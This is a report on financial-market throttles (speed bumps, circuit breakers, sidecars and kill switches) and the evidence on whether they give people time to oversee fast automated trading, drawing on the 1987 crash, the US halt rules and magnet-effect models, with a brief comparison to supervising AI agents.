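# Does deliberately slowing automated agents improve human oversight? The evidence from financial markets

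## Automated trading and the devices that slow or stop it

In automated trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, futures and other financial instruments, setting the timing, price or size of each order with little human involvement. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) puts the algorithms' share of US stock volume at 92 percent in 2019. Because these programs act faster than anyone can follow, exchanges and regulators have adopted measures since the late 1980s to slow, pause or stop them. This report calls all such measures "throttles". They range from a delay of 350 millionths of a second to a shutdown that lasts until someone restarts the system.

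Defenders of throttles argue that a pause gives people time to judge and act. Critics reply that traders who see a pause coming will rush to trade before it and make matters worse. Others would rather rely on automatic limits than on people intervening under pressure. Financial markets have the longest record for checking these claims. That record also interests people who work on AI agents (AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction), because they too have to supervise systems faster than themselves.

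### From an order to a trade

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept release on equity market structure* (2010) names better technology for generating, routing and executing orders as a primary driver of the change in share trading. A trading firm's program generates an order when incoming prices or other data meet the program's rules. The firm's systems then reject the order if it breaks a pre-trade limit on size, price or exposure. If the order passes, routing software picks an exchange and sends it there, and the exchange's matching system pairs it with an opposing buy or sell order.

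A market order trades immediately at the best available price. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, and if nobody will trade at that price, it waits in the order book, the exchange's list of unfilled orders. The highest price among the waiting buy orders is the bid, the lowest among the waiting sell orders is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread.

Market makers, firms that offer to buy and to sell the same thing at the same time, supply much of the pool of waiting orders. They profit from the spread between their two prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading*. A market maker that bids $50.00 and asks $50.02 earns a spread of two cents on every share it both buys and sells. But if news suddenly lowers the share's value to $49.90, a faster trader can sell to the market maker at $50.00 before it cancels its bid. Economists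 call the market maker's loss adverse selection.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very quickly and hold positions briefly, act on both sides of that exchange. According to *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023), they typically narrow the spread when they make markets, partly because they can cancel quotes so fast. When they pick off other firms' outdated quotes, the slower market makers may widen their spreads to cover the expected losses.

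Liquidity is how much people can trade quickly without moving the price much, and it depends on offers to buy and sell that their owners can withdraw in a fraction of a second. Suppose the order book holds bids for 1,000 shares at $50.00 and another 1,000 at $49.99, and the next bid, a large one, is at $49.50. A market order to sell 1,500 shares lowers the price by one cent. If the market makers behind the first two bids cancel them a moment earlier, the same order goes through at $49.50, and the price falls one percent without any news or unusual selling.

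Henrichs and colleagues looked for real cases in 100 heavily traded US stocks. They counted every run of more than ten trades that moved a price by over 0.8 percent in one direction in under 1.5 seconds, and found 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. However, 492 of the 2021 runs occurred on one day, 28 January, during a short squeeze, so the underlying rise was smaller. The spread tended to widen before the price jumped, and the largest jumps in quotes came with little trading. They infer that cancelled orders left a gap in the order book and a market order then moved the price across it. They could not confirm this because their data showed only the best bid and ask, not the full book.

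Many programs can also withdraw at once, since they pull back under the same conditions. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and rebounded within minutes, some firms stopped bidding and others switched to manual trading but could handle only a few securities, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concludes that algorithmic trading has improved many measures of liquidity in normal conditions, but that some types of it may make periods of stress worse.

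### Throttles by length

The shortest throttles are speed bumps, which are fixed or random delays that an exchange adds to incoming orders. Most of the speed bumps that Aramian and Comerton-Forde review exempt some messages from the delay, so that a market maker has a chance to correct an outdated quote before a faster trader trades against it.

CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a pause of a few seconds on the company's futures exchanges. Matching stops, but traders can still enter, change and cancel futures orders. When a timer runs out, software calculates the price at which trading would resume. If that price falls inside a widened range, the market reopens; if not, the timer restarts, up to a maximum number of rounds. CME also operates circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when a price or index moves by a set amount. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit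 Breakers* gives two minutes as the usual halt after a large move within an hour, and the company's *What are Dynamic Circuit Breakers?* gives five seconds for halts near the close.

The investor guide *Stock market circuit breakers* describes two layers of trading controls for US shares. The first is a price band for each stock, set around its average price over the previous five minutes. Trades may not execute outside the band, and trading in the stock halts only if the price gets stuck at the edge. The second layer is a market-wide halt tied to the S&P 500 index. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, describes an intermediate device used in Korea, the sidecar, which suspends computer-driven program orders but leaves other trading open.

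A kill switch acts on one trader instead of a whole market, cancelling that trader's open orders and blocking new ones. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which also passed into UK law, requires firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at every venue immediately. It separately requires a counter that disables a trading system after a preset number of repeated executions.

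| Throttle | Length | What triggers it | What ends it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed bump (US, Canada, Germany) | 350 microseconds to 9 milliseconds | An order of a covered type arrives | The delay runs out | Aramian and Comerton-Forde |
| Short exchange pause (CME futures) | A few seconds, repeatable | The price moves a set number of ticks within a set time | A timer and an automatic price check, unless staff intervene | CME Group |
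| Futures circuit breaker (CME energy and metals) | 2 minutes | The price moves 10 percent within a rolling hour | A timer | CME Group |
| Sidecar (Korea's main KOSPI market) | 5 minutes, for program orders in one direction | Index futures move 5 percent and stay there for one minute | A timer | Lee |
| Single-stock halt (US) | 5 minutes | The price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | A timer | *Stock market circuit breakers* |
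| Market-wide halt (US) | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | The S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 percent before 3:25 p.m., or 20 percent at any time | A timer, or the next trading day | *Stock market circuit breakers* |
| Kill switch worked by a preset limit (EU and UK) | No fixed length | A strategy reaches its maximum number of repeated executions | A designated member of staff re-enables the system | European Commission |
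| Kill switch worked by a person (EU and UK) | No fixed length | Someone at the trading firm uses it in an emergency | The firm decides to resume | European Commission |

Every throttle in the table down to the market-wide halt can start and finish without a human decision. The triggers respond to orders and prices, so a faulty program can cause its owner large losses without setting off a halt if it doesn't move the market far enough. Only the kill switches require a person to act before trading can restart.

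Pre-trade limits and price bands do not fit on this scale because they block particular orders or trades and let the rest continue. The European rules still give people a small role here. If a firm wants to send an order that its own limits have blocked, its risk managers must verify the exception and a designated individual must authorise it.

### How long oversight takes

Human oversight of an automated trader is a person's ability to notice a fault, understand it, decide what to do and act before the harm is done. A throttle improves oversight only if it helps someone complete all four steps in time. Published timings exist for some of these steps, and most are best read as minimums.

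People usually notice a problem through an alert. The European regulation requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor it in real time, with alerts no later than five seconds after the event. Under the rules for trading venues on EUR-Lex, alerts must also come within five seconds "in order to be effective". Several seconds may therefore pass before anyone is alerted. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) puts the quickest time in which a person can then notice a cue and physically react at about one second in many areas of human activity.

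Johnson and colleagues illustrate how long understanding takes with the example of a chess grandmaster, who needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. She is an expert with one question to answer about a familiar board, whereas a trader whose algorithm has started to lose money has to work out whether the cause is a software error, a bad data feed or real news. Timings for the trader's task are hard to find.

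The same goes for deciding, which may mean finding a colleague with the authority to decide. To allow for this, the European regulation requires firms to test whether the right staff can reach each other in an emergency. Acting on the decision can take another conversation. The regulation's *General organisational requirements* require compliance staff either to have direct access to the kill switch or to be in contact at all times with someone who does.

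The closest figure for the whole chain comes from driving research. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles per hour took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control from the automation when nothing was going wrong. People on trading floors would probably need longer, because the drivers knew from the takeover request when to act and what to do, so they had no fault to find and little to decide.

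By these figures, a speed bump is far too short for a person to use. The 350-microsecond delay at the US exchange IEX is roughly a three-thousandth of a one-second reaction, and nine milliseconds is less than a hundredth. A pause of a few seconds might be long enough for someone with a prepared response and a finger near the button, though the slowest of the Southampton drivers would not have reacted in time. CME's halt near the close lasts five seconds, so an alert delayed to the European limit could arrive just as trading resumes.

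Five minutes is more than eleven times as long as the slowest driver took. That seems long enough to recognise a familiar fault and stop the program, but perhaps not to trace an unfamiliar one. What people are allowed to do during a pause also matters. CME lets traders cancel futures orders during its short pause, whereas the Korea Exchange does not let them cancel or correct held orders during a sidecar on KOSDAQ, its secondary market.

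Once a kill switch has stopped a trading program, the firm can take all day to understand what happened, although it still has to manage whatever positions the program left behind. But when a person operates the switch, that person first needs time to notice the problem, understand it and decide to stop the program. An automatic halt creates time for oversight without anyone having to act first.

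Some price jumps end too quickly to trigger a trading halt. Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 jumps of more than 0.8 percent between 2006 and 2011 that each lasted under 1.5 seconds. A US single-stock halt begins only after the price has been at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds. A jump of 0.8 percent would not reach the edge of even the narrowest band, which extends 5 percent in each direction.

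### Calmer prices and better oversight

Exchanges and regulators usually justify trading halts as time for traders to calm down, reflect on the news and reassess, a rationale Sifat and Mohamad (2020) describe in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*. After the flash crash, Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the US futures regulator, asked for "deep breath mechanisms", but their purpose in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* is to let markets restore order and liquidity. That purpose concerns market quality, which includes the spread, the volume on offer near the best price, the size of price swings and the speed at which prices absorb news.

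Researchers also mostly measure market quality. The speed-bump studies reviewed by Aramian and Comerton-Forde cover spreads, depth, trading volume, adverse selection and spending on fast technology. None of these measures shows whether someone caught a malfunctioning program. The choice is understandable, because exchanges publish millions of prices and quotes, while firms seldom disclose what happened at their monitoring desks.

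Prices can settle after a pause without any overseer being involved. One possibility is that the automated systems reset. When CME's short pause begins, its system cancels the standing bulk quotes in the related options markets, so those markets reopen on fresh quotes whether or not a person has checked them. New traders may also arrive. Sifat and Mohamad cite a model by Kodres and O'Brien (1994) in which circuit breakers help liquidity providers who cannot watch the market constantly. Some of the new traders may be people exercising judgement, but someone who buys a share because it looks cheap is judging its price, and the faulty program that lowered the price may still be running. A third possibility is that a person at the responsible firm found the fault and stopped it. Ten minutes later, the spread can be just as narrow and prices just as steady in all three cases.

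Oversight can also succeed while market quality gets worse. If a risk manager correctly shuts down a large market maker's faulty algorithm, its bids and offers leave the order book and the spread widens. In a study of spreads, this would count as harm. Assessing oversight requires evidence of when the alert reached someone, what that person thought the problem was, which control they used, and how much damage the algorithm had done by then.

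## The case for slowing: time for people to judge and act

The modern argument for halting markets comes from the crash of October 1987. Between the close on Tuesday 13 October and the close on Monday 19 October, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 31 percent. It lost 22.6 percent on the Monday alone. President Reagan gave a commission 60 days to find out what had happened. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) produced what people usually call the Brady Report, after its chairman Nicholas Brady, and recommended circuit breakers that would cover shares, futures and options together. Most of the world's financial markets have since adopted price limits or trading halts, according to Kim and Yang (2004), in *What makes circuit breakers attractive to financial markets?*

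### Program trading in October 1987

The task force traced the first falls to news of a larger US trade deficit than traders expected and of a bill in Congress to remove tax benefits from corporate takeovers. It blamed much of what followed on mechanical selling, above all from a strategy called portfolio insurance. Pension funds and other institutions used computer models to work out how much of their money to keep in shares at each level of the market. When prices fell, funds following the models were supposed to sell at whatever price they could get. After a 10 percent fall, a fund following a typical model was supposed to sell more than 20 percent of its portfolio.

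Most portfolio insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, instead of shares. Their selling pushed the futures below the value of the shares in the index, so other firms bought the cheaper futures and sold the shares. This trade, called index arbitrage, spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the New York Stock Exchange. As share prices fell, the insurers had to sell more to follow their models.

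Under their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by Friday's close, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could guess that the insurers had more to sell, and sold ahead of them. On Monday, index arbitrage and other program sales came to $4 billion, almost a fifth of all selling on the New York exchange. The insurers also sold heavily in futures.

People still had a part in these decisions. The task force describes one client that followed its portfolio insurance adviser's instructions exactly from Wednesday to Friday. Over the weekend the adviser told it that, under the model, it now had to sell 70 percent of its remaining shares on Monday. The New York exchange had closed for more than 65 hours, far longer than any circuit breaker, but this time to reflect did not stop the selling. The exchange's automated order system held almost $500 million of sell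 orders before Monday's opening. A defender of halts could reply that during a good halt, unlike a weekend, the exchange collects orders and tells possible buyers how many shares are for sale.

### What the Brady Report wanted from a halt

The task force said trading halts had three purposes, one of which was to let firms "settle up and ensure that everyone is solvent". On Tuesday 20 October, some clearinghouses, the bodies that guarantee trades, made payments late, and rumours spread that clearinghouses or large firms might fail. Lenders grew reluctant to finance traders. The task force blamed the complexity of the payment system rather than a real shortage of money. Staff can usually find out whether a firm can pay by checking its accounts and calling its banks, so extra time clearly helps people to judge in this case.

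A halt was also meant to give traders a chance to "pause, evaluate, inhibit panic, and publicize order imbalances". An order imbalance is the gap between the number of shares people want to sell and the number others want to buy. If an exchange publishes it, investors who think the price has fallen too far can see the opportunity and buy.

The remaining job was to correct what the task force called the "illusion of liquidity". Portfolio insurers had assumed they could sell huge amounts quickly, which was true for any one of them but not for all at once. That assumption is harder to hold when traders know that a rule can halt the market. This benefit comes before any crisis, when people design their trading strategies, so it doesn't depend on anyone thinking clearly during a 15-minute break.

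Critics objected that halts trap investors who want to leave the market. The most persuasive part of the task force's case is its reply that trading stops in a violent market anyway. In October 1987 the New York exchange's order system clogged, phone lines jammed, some market makers became hard to reach, and exchanges improvised halts in individual shares, options and futures. The task force therefore saw the choice as one between a halt that everyone knows about in advance and "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The argument is weaker today for faults within a single firm, because a market with modern systems may keep executing a faulty program's orders without strain.

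### Why buyers stay away

Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein, two economists on the task force's staff, later turned the point about missing buyers into a formal theory. In *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (1991), they argue that investors who believe shares are cheap fail to rush in and end a crash because they do not know what price they will pay.

Suppose an investor thinks a share is worth $100, and the last trade was at $90. She sends a market order, and pays $84 if few other buyers turn up before it executes or $104 if many do. With even odds she pays $94 on average, which is less than she thinks the share is worth, but half the time she overpays. If she dislikes risk, she orders fewer shares than she would at a guaranteed price of $94.

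Now suppose a much larger wave of selling arrives. Nobody knows how many buyers will respond, so the possible prices spread further apart, say to $74 and $114. The average is still $94, but the investor could now overpay by $14, so she orders even less, or waits. Other investors reason the same way, so buying nearly stops when selling is heaviest, and the price falls well below what buyers and sellers would have agreed on if they could all have seen each other's orders.

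A limit order solves only part of the problem. The investor can refuse to pay more than $95, but she has to choose that limit before she sees what other people are doing. If the price then drops because of bad news she has missed, her order buys a share worth less than she thought. Greenwald and Stein argue that neither market orders nor limit orders let traders base their demand on all the information they would need to reach the "Walrasian" outcome, the prices and trades that would result if everyone's planned purchases and sales balanced.

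A halt can supply some of that information. The exchange stops matching orders one by one, collects them, and publishes the imbalance between buy and sell orders and a likely reopening price. When trading resumes, it executes the collected orders together at a single price. Until then, the investor can change her order as the published figures change. She has a good idea of what she will pay, so she is willing to buy more.

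The theory depends on several assumptions:

- Some investors have money available and would buy if they knew the price.
- The sellers are selling because they need to, or because a formula requires it, and not because they know something bad about the shares. If they do know something, the halt only delays a correct fall.
- The halt produces information that traders could not get while the market was open.
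- The amount of selling does not depend on the halt rule. This fails if people sell early for fear of being locked in, which is the magnet effect.

Greenwald and Stein claim only that well-designed circuit breakers "may help". Other theorists view circuit breakers less favourably, but the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that halts look better in models where traders have unequal access to information, as they do in real markets.

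*Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993) examines a small stock market with a design close to this one. In October 1987, the market had circuit breakers and disclosed order imbalances for an hour before its auction. The halts reduced the imbalance at the next day's opening and the initial price loss, but did not affect where prices ended up. This fits the theory fairly well, since buyers who can see an imbalance should soften the first drop without changing what the shares are worth.

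All of this concerns market quality. The investor in the example needs information about a price, and a computer program given the same figures could respond just as well. Greenwald and Stein's model supports gathering and publishing orders during a halt, but it gives no reason to think that someone will use the halt to find a faulty algorithm.

### The current US rule

US exchanges adopted their first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988 and have changed them repeatedly. The table draws on two documents. *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022) is the SEC order that made the current rule permanent. In the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges and their industry advisers defended the rule.

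| From | Fall since the previous close | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow down 250 or 400 points (then about 12 or 19 percent) | 1 or 2 hours |
| 1996 | The same | 30 minutes or 1 hour |
| 1997 | Dow down 350 or 550 points (then about 5.4 or 8.5 percent) | 30 minutes or 1 hour |
| 1998 | Dow down 10, 20 or 30 percent | Early in the day: 1 hour, 2 hours or the rest of the day |
| 2012 | S&P 500 down 7, 13 or 20 percent | 15 minutes, 15 minutes or the rest of the day |

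Under the 2012 rule, all US exchanges stop trading shares and share options at the same time. The 7 and 13 percent halts can each happen only once a day, and the 3:25 p.m. cut-off for both lets the market close normally at 4 p.m.

Officials justify the halts in much the same words as the Brady Report. The SEC calls them opportunities "to assess market conditions and systemic stress". In March 2020, when trading first halted under the 2012 thresholds, the New York exchange's president, Stacey Cunningham, said that with a halt "everyone gets a chance to see what's happening". *Can Circuit Breakers Calm a Market Panic?* (Barhat, 2020) quotes her and Greg McBride, an analyst at the financial services firm Bankrate.com, who compares a halt to counting to ten before saying something rash. When programs cause a stampede of selling, McBride says, "There's no grown up in the room" to ask whether it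 is correct.

The thresholds are a compromise. In October 1997 a fall of only 4.5 percent stopped the market, and the industry decided that the trigger was too low. In May 2010 the market fell about 9 percent without reaching the 10 percent trigger, and the industry decided that this one was too high. The Working Group admits that nobody can set the levels with "surgical precision", but considers a 7 percent fall rare enough because the S&P 500 had fallen that far within a day only 16 times since 1962. The SEC accepted the levels, even though it found no conclusive evidence that halts calm prices.

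The justification for the length of the halts is weaker where human judgement is concerned. The exchanges halved the halts in 1996, citing better technology for handling large order imbalances. Computers now process orders much faster than in 1988, but people probably do not diagnose unfamiliar problems any faster. The SEC considers 15 minutes appropriate for people to assess the market, but neither its order nor the Working Group's report measures how long this takes.

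A change made in October 2020 closely follows Greenwald and Stein's logic. Futures on the S&P 500 now resume trading ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, which gives investors five minutes to see a market price before the auctions that reopen share trading.

### The arithmetic of supervision

For oversight of a faulty program, the case for slowing comes down to a short formula:

*harm before the stop = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)*

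Here, detecting a problem includes understanding what has gone wrong. The formula applies to any automated system that does damage at a steady rate, such as a trading program or an AI agent.

Suppose a faulty trading program loses $100,000 a minute. Its owners need six minutes to notice and understand the problem, one to decide what to do and one to shut the program down, so they lose $800,000. If they responded in four minutes, they would lose $400,000. In theory, a throttle that halved the program's speed would save them the same amount, provided they still responded in eight minutes.

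In practice a slower fault can take longer to notice. Suppose the firm's alarm goes off once losses reach $200,000. At full speed that takes two minutes, and the staff need another six to understand, decide and act. At half speed the alarm takes four minutes, so the fault lasts ten minutes and costs the firm $500,000. The throttle reduces losses only after the alarm, while people are working on the problem.

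A complete halt does better if it comes early and lasts long enough. Suppose trading stops three minutes after the fault begins and resumes five minutes later. If the owners shut the program down just as the market reopens, they lose $300,000. If they need ten minutes from the start of the fault, the program runs for another two minutes and the loss rises to $500,000. These figures hold only if the damage stops when trading does. A firm that has already bought shares by mistake can't sell them during the halt, and the price may be worse when trading resumes.

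The formula also omits the cost of slowing a program that is working properly. Suppose that running at half speed costs the firm $1,000 a day in good trades, and that a serious fault occurs once in 500 trading days. Over those 500 days, the firm gives up $500,000 to save $300,000. A halt that begins only when something looks wrong avoids most of that cost, but it will sometimes interrupt sound decisions. George Gould, a US Treasury official, told Congress soon after the crash that prices must be free to adjust to new levels, and that narrow limits causing frequent shutdowns would be self-defeating (Gould 1988). Moser (1990), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, adds that a halt in futures trading stops institutions from using them to manage their risks. During a halt, a fund that has correctly decided to protect itself has to wait.

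Finally, the formula assumes that people use the time well. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2002), in *Circuit Breakers with Uncertainty about the Presence of Informed Agents*, tested something close to this in laboratory markets where traders were unsure whether others had private information. In periods when nobody had any, traders still appeared to infer that somebody did, and their trading moved prices away from the asset's true value. Circuit breakers did not prevent this. The experiment measured prices, not the supervision of programs, but supervisors could easily make a similar mistake. Someone who sees a program selling fast during a crash may assume that it is reacting to real news, and decide during the pause to leave it running.

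## The case against halts: traders act before the halt comes

Greenwald and Stein's case for halts is weaker if there is a magnet effect, because traders who sell early for fear of being locked in may cause the halt they fear. Sifat and Mohamad trace the idea to 1989, when Lehmann hinted at it and Miller suggested traders would rush towards a barrier if they doubted they could close their positions later.

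### Bringing trades forward

*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) models this idea formally. In the model, some investors have to trade for reasons unrelated to the price, such as a fund that owes cash to departing clients. If the market might halt before they finish, they trade earlier than they otherwise would, when fewer people are ready to take the other side, so their orders move the price more.

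Suppose the market is down 6 percent at 2 p.m., and several funds together must sell $1 billion of shares by the close. They plan to sell half at 2 p.m. and half at 3 p.m. Each half lowers the index by half a percentage point, and new buyers make up the loss within the hour, so the index is never down more than 6.5 percent. But if trading halts when the index is down 7 percent, no fund wants to be left with unsold shares, so they all sell everything at 2 p.m. The index drops by a full point and the market halts. Each fund acted sensibly given what it expected the others to do, and there was no bad news about any company.

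In his later review, *Stock market circuit breakers*, Subrahmanyam adds that without a halt rule, traders in a falling market can count on being able to sell. A halt rule removes that assurance, which may itself start a panic. The Brady Report argues that trading breaks down in a crash anyway, but this is less convincing for modern electronic markets, where traders can usually still sell, though perhaps at a terrible price.

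A threshold can also make traders hold back. The same review describes a 1997 model by Subrahmanyam in which well-informed investors split their large orders to avoid triggering a halt. Small orders then carry more risk of adverse selection, so market makers widen the spread on them, which hurts ordinary investors. In the 1994 model, when a halt would close a large market and a smaller one together, traders move to the smaller one beforehand, and price swings increase there.

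### The optimist and the pessimist

In Subrahmanyam's model, traders need to sell and fear missing their chance. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result with a model of investors who borrow. An earlier draft with the same title (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) includes a detailed numerical example.

The draft's model covers one trading day and one stock, which represents the whole market. The stock makes a single payment at the end of the day, and news during the day changes how large investors expect it to be. One kind of investor has correct beliefs, while the other is too pessimistic and expects the payment to grow by 2 percentage points less over the day than the first kind does. Each kind knows what the other believes, and neither changes its mind.

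They trade because they disagree. The optimist borrows money from the pessimist to hold more stock than she could otherwise afford. The pessimist also sells the stock short, meaning that he sells shares he doesn't own. In the numerical example, the optimist has 90 percent of all wealth, and the draft's formula for a market without halts puts her opening position at nearly three times the supply of stock. The circuit breaker closes the market for the rest of the day if the price falls 5 percent from its opening level.

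While the market is open, the optimist can manage her debt by selling shares and repaying part of the loan when the price falls. After a halt she can't sell, but news keeps arriving. In this model the stock could lose almost any amount of its value before the day ends, so any debt could ruin her. She won't take that risk, so she must be free of debt when the halt begins.

Somebody has to hold the shares she gives up, and only the pessimist is left. With nobody borrowing, he can't lend his money out, so the price has to fall until he is content to put all of it into the stock. Two short formulas describe the change:

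*price without a circuit breaker = 1 ÷ (w/H + (1 − w)/L)*

*price at a halt = L*

Here *H* is the price the stock would have if everyone were an optimist, *L* is the price if everyone were a pessimist, and *w* is the optimist's share of total wealth. The first formula is a kind of average that gives more weight to the richer investor. At a halt, the pessimist alone sets the price, regardless of how wealth is divided.

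A quarter of the way through the day, with *H* at $100, the pessimist values the stock about 1.5 percent lower, at $98.50, because three-quarters of the day remains. If the optimist has 90 percent of the wealth, the price is $99.85 without a circuit breaker and $98.50 at a halt, or 1.4 percent less. In the draft's own calculation, the gap at this time of day is at most 1.2 percent, because the optimist has already lost some of her wealth in the falling market. Three-quarters of the way through the day, the gap is at most 0.3 percent, because the two investors have less time left to disagree about.

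The lower price also affects trading before the halt. In the model, the current price depends on what each investor expects the stock to be worth when trading ends, either at the normal close or at a halt. As the threshold gets closer, a halt becomes more likely, so the low halt price has a larger effect on the current price. The optimist starts selling early, partly because the stock has become riskier to hold with borrowed money. Chen and colleagues call this "self-predatory" trading because her sales lower the value of the shares she still owns.

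A circuit breaker raises volatility, a measure of how much the price moves, much more than it lowers the price. In the numerical case, volatility never exceeds about 3.2 percent a day without a circuit breaker. With one, it reaches 6 percent at the threshold if the halt comes a quarter of the way through the day, and 4.5 percent if it comes three-quarters of the way through. At 6 percent, news that lowers the expected payment by 1 percent lowers the price by about 2 percent, and half of that drop is due to the approaching halt.

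The draft uses this extra volatility to define the magnet effect. It compares the chance that the price will reach the threshold within the next 10, 30 or 90 minutes with the chance that it would reach the same level without a circuit breaker. When the price is far from the threshold, the two chances are almost equal. As the price gets closer, the chance becomes higher with the circuit breaker, and the gap grows until the price is so near that it will almost certainly reach the threshold either way. A regulator who chooses a threshold using price records from before the circuit breaker existed will therefore underestimate how often trading will halt.

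Whether such a market looks calmer depends on the measure. In the numerical example, the circuit breaker makes a gap of more than 6.5 percent between the day's highest and lowest prices less likely, but a gap of 4.5 to 6.5 percent more likely. It also makes days of very high volatility more common.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Strangely, a halt in the model disturbs the market more when there are fewer pessimists. If the optimist and the pessimist in the example above each had half the wealth, the price without a circuit breaker would be $99.24, so it would fall less to reach $98.50.

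This result is fragile because it depends on the optimist repaying all her debt. She does so because the stock could lose nearly all its value before the market reopens. Chen and colleagues also tried a version in which the payment can't fall below about half its starting value, so she can safely keep some debt during a halt. The circuit breaker still lowers the price and raises volatility when she starts with 30 or 60 percent of the wealth, but both effects reverse when she starts with 90 percent, as in the main numerical case. The direction of the result is therefore more believable when wealth is fairly evenly divided between optimists and pessimists than in the case that produces the 6 percent figure.

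The length of the halt matters at least as much. The model's market closes for the day after a 5 percent fall. In the US, a 7 percent fall halts trading for 15 minutes, and only a 20 percent fall closes the market for the day. Two investors who disagree by 2 percent over a whole trading day disagree by less than 0.1 percent over 15 minutes. By the model's logic, a 15-minute halt should therefore lower prices far less than closing for the day, unless traders expect a second halt or doubt that they will be able to trade when the market reopens. Those doubts are likely to be strongest in a real crash.

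### Who is better off

Subrahmanyam's review cites Fama's (1989) argument that high volatility does no harm in itself if it comes from reasonable changes in what investors believe. An economist judging a halt therefore has to consider how the blocked trades would have affected the people making them.

In the published model by Chen and colleagues, a circuit breaker's effect on overall welfare depends on why people trade. Some trades share risk. The owner of a building firm, whose income already depends on the economy, may want to sell shares to someone with a secure salary. Both would gain from the sale, but a halt leaves the risk with the owner, who is less able to bear it. Other trades are bets based on mistaken beliefs, and a halt can protect people from losses on them. In the model, a circuit breaker lowers welfare if risk sharing matters more than irrational speculation, and can raise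 it if speculation matters more.

This protection is small in the draft's numerical example. The pessimist is wrong, so on average he loses money to the optimist for as long as they trade. Her share of total wealth rises from 90 percent to an average of 90.43 percent by the end of the day without a circuit breaker, and to 90.36 percent with one. The circuit breaker also rules out her most extreme losses, but makes it much more likely that her share ends the day more than 10 percent below where it started. A regulator who wants to protect the mistaken side also has to know which side is mistaken.

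Traders can also rush to sell when there is no risk of a halt, as they did in 1987 when they sold ahead of the portfolio insurers. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, model such a run. Investors may all suddenly need cash, either now or later. A market maker will buy their shares but dislikes holding too many, so each further sale gets a lower price. Some investors who don't yet need cash therefore sell now, to get ahead of the others in case the need comes later. If it never comes, their sales were unnecessary.

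A halt can prevent these wasted sales, but it also blocks people who need cash now, and a regulator may be unable to tell the two groups of sellers apart. In this model, the threshold should be loose when many investors probably need cash already, and tight when a later need is moderately likely. If a later need is possible but unlikely, a threshold that is too tight backfires because it limits what people can lose by selling early, so more of them do. Bongaerts and colleagues also find that a market is better off without a circuit breaker under some conditions. Their model weakens the general objection to halts by showing that a halt can stop a rush as well as start one, but it also shows that a good threshold is hard to choose.

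### What the magnet effect needs

A halt can prompt traders to act early only if they know roughly where its threshold is. The US market-wide thresholds are public, but outsiders normally cannot see the limit at which a trading firm's kill switch will stop a program. A speed bump has no threshold, because it delays every order of a covered type. The objection therefore applies to circuit breakers, price bands and sidecars, but hardly at all to the other throttles.

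Traders also need time to act. People and programs can both get out before a halt if the market slides for an hour, but if a price jumps past its limit in under a second, people can't react in time and programs may not be able to either.

Finally, being unable to trade during a halt must hurt the trader. It hurts most if the trader has borrowed money, must sell by a deadline, or expects important news during the halt. It hurts less if the halt is short or the trader can protect the position in another market that stays open. The two main theories make different predictions about rising markets, which data could test. Subrahmanyam's reasoning predicts a magnet effect in both rising and falling markets, because buyers can fear missing a rise just as sellers can fear being stuck in a fall. In the 2017 draft, the pessimist sets the price at any halt, including one that follows a rise. An upper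 threshold therefore holds prices down and makes them steadier, and the magnet effect appears only in falling markets.

None of these models measures human oversight. A program stuck in a loop won't trade faster as the halt threshold approaches, but the people and programs around it may. Their rush could help the firm responsible by triggering the halt sooner, which would stop the faulty program earlier. It could also hide the fault, because one program's mistaken sales are harder to spot when many others are selling. Knowing about the halt may also make people less watchful. Sifat and Mohamad cite an argument by Fong (1996) that informed traders have less reason to follow prices if they know that a halt will alert them. The same could apply to the staff who supervise trading programs.

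### Hidden and random triggers

If traders rush because they can see the threshold, exchanges could hide it. *Mechanisms Used By Trading Venues To Manage Extreme Volatility* (2018), a report by IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, notes that exchanges may keep exact thresholds from the public to prevent manipulation. A trader who is losing money could otherwise push the price over the threshold on purpose to stop the market. Gomber, Clapham and colleagues (2016), in *Circuit Breakers*, surveyed exchanges around the world and found that 92 percent published their thresholds in full, while three exchanges gave only general information.

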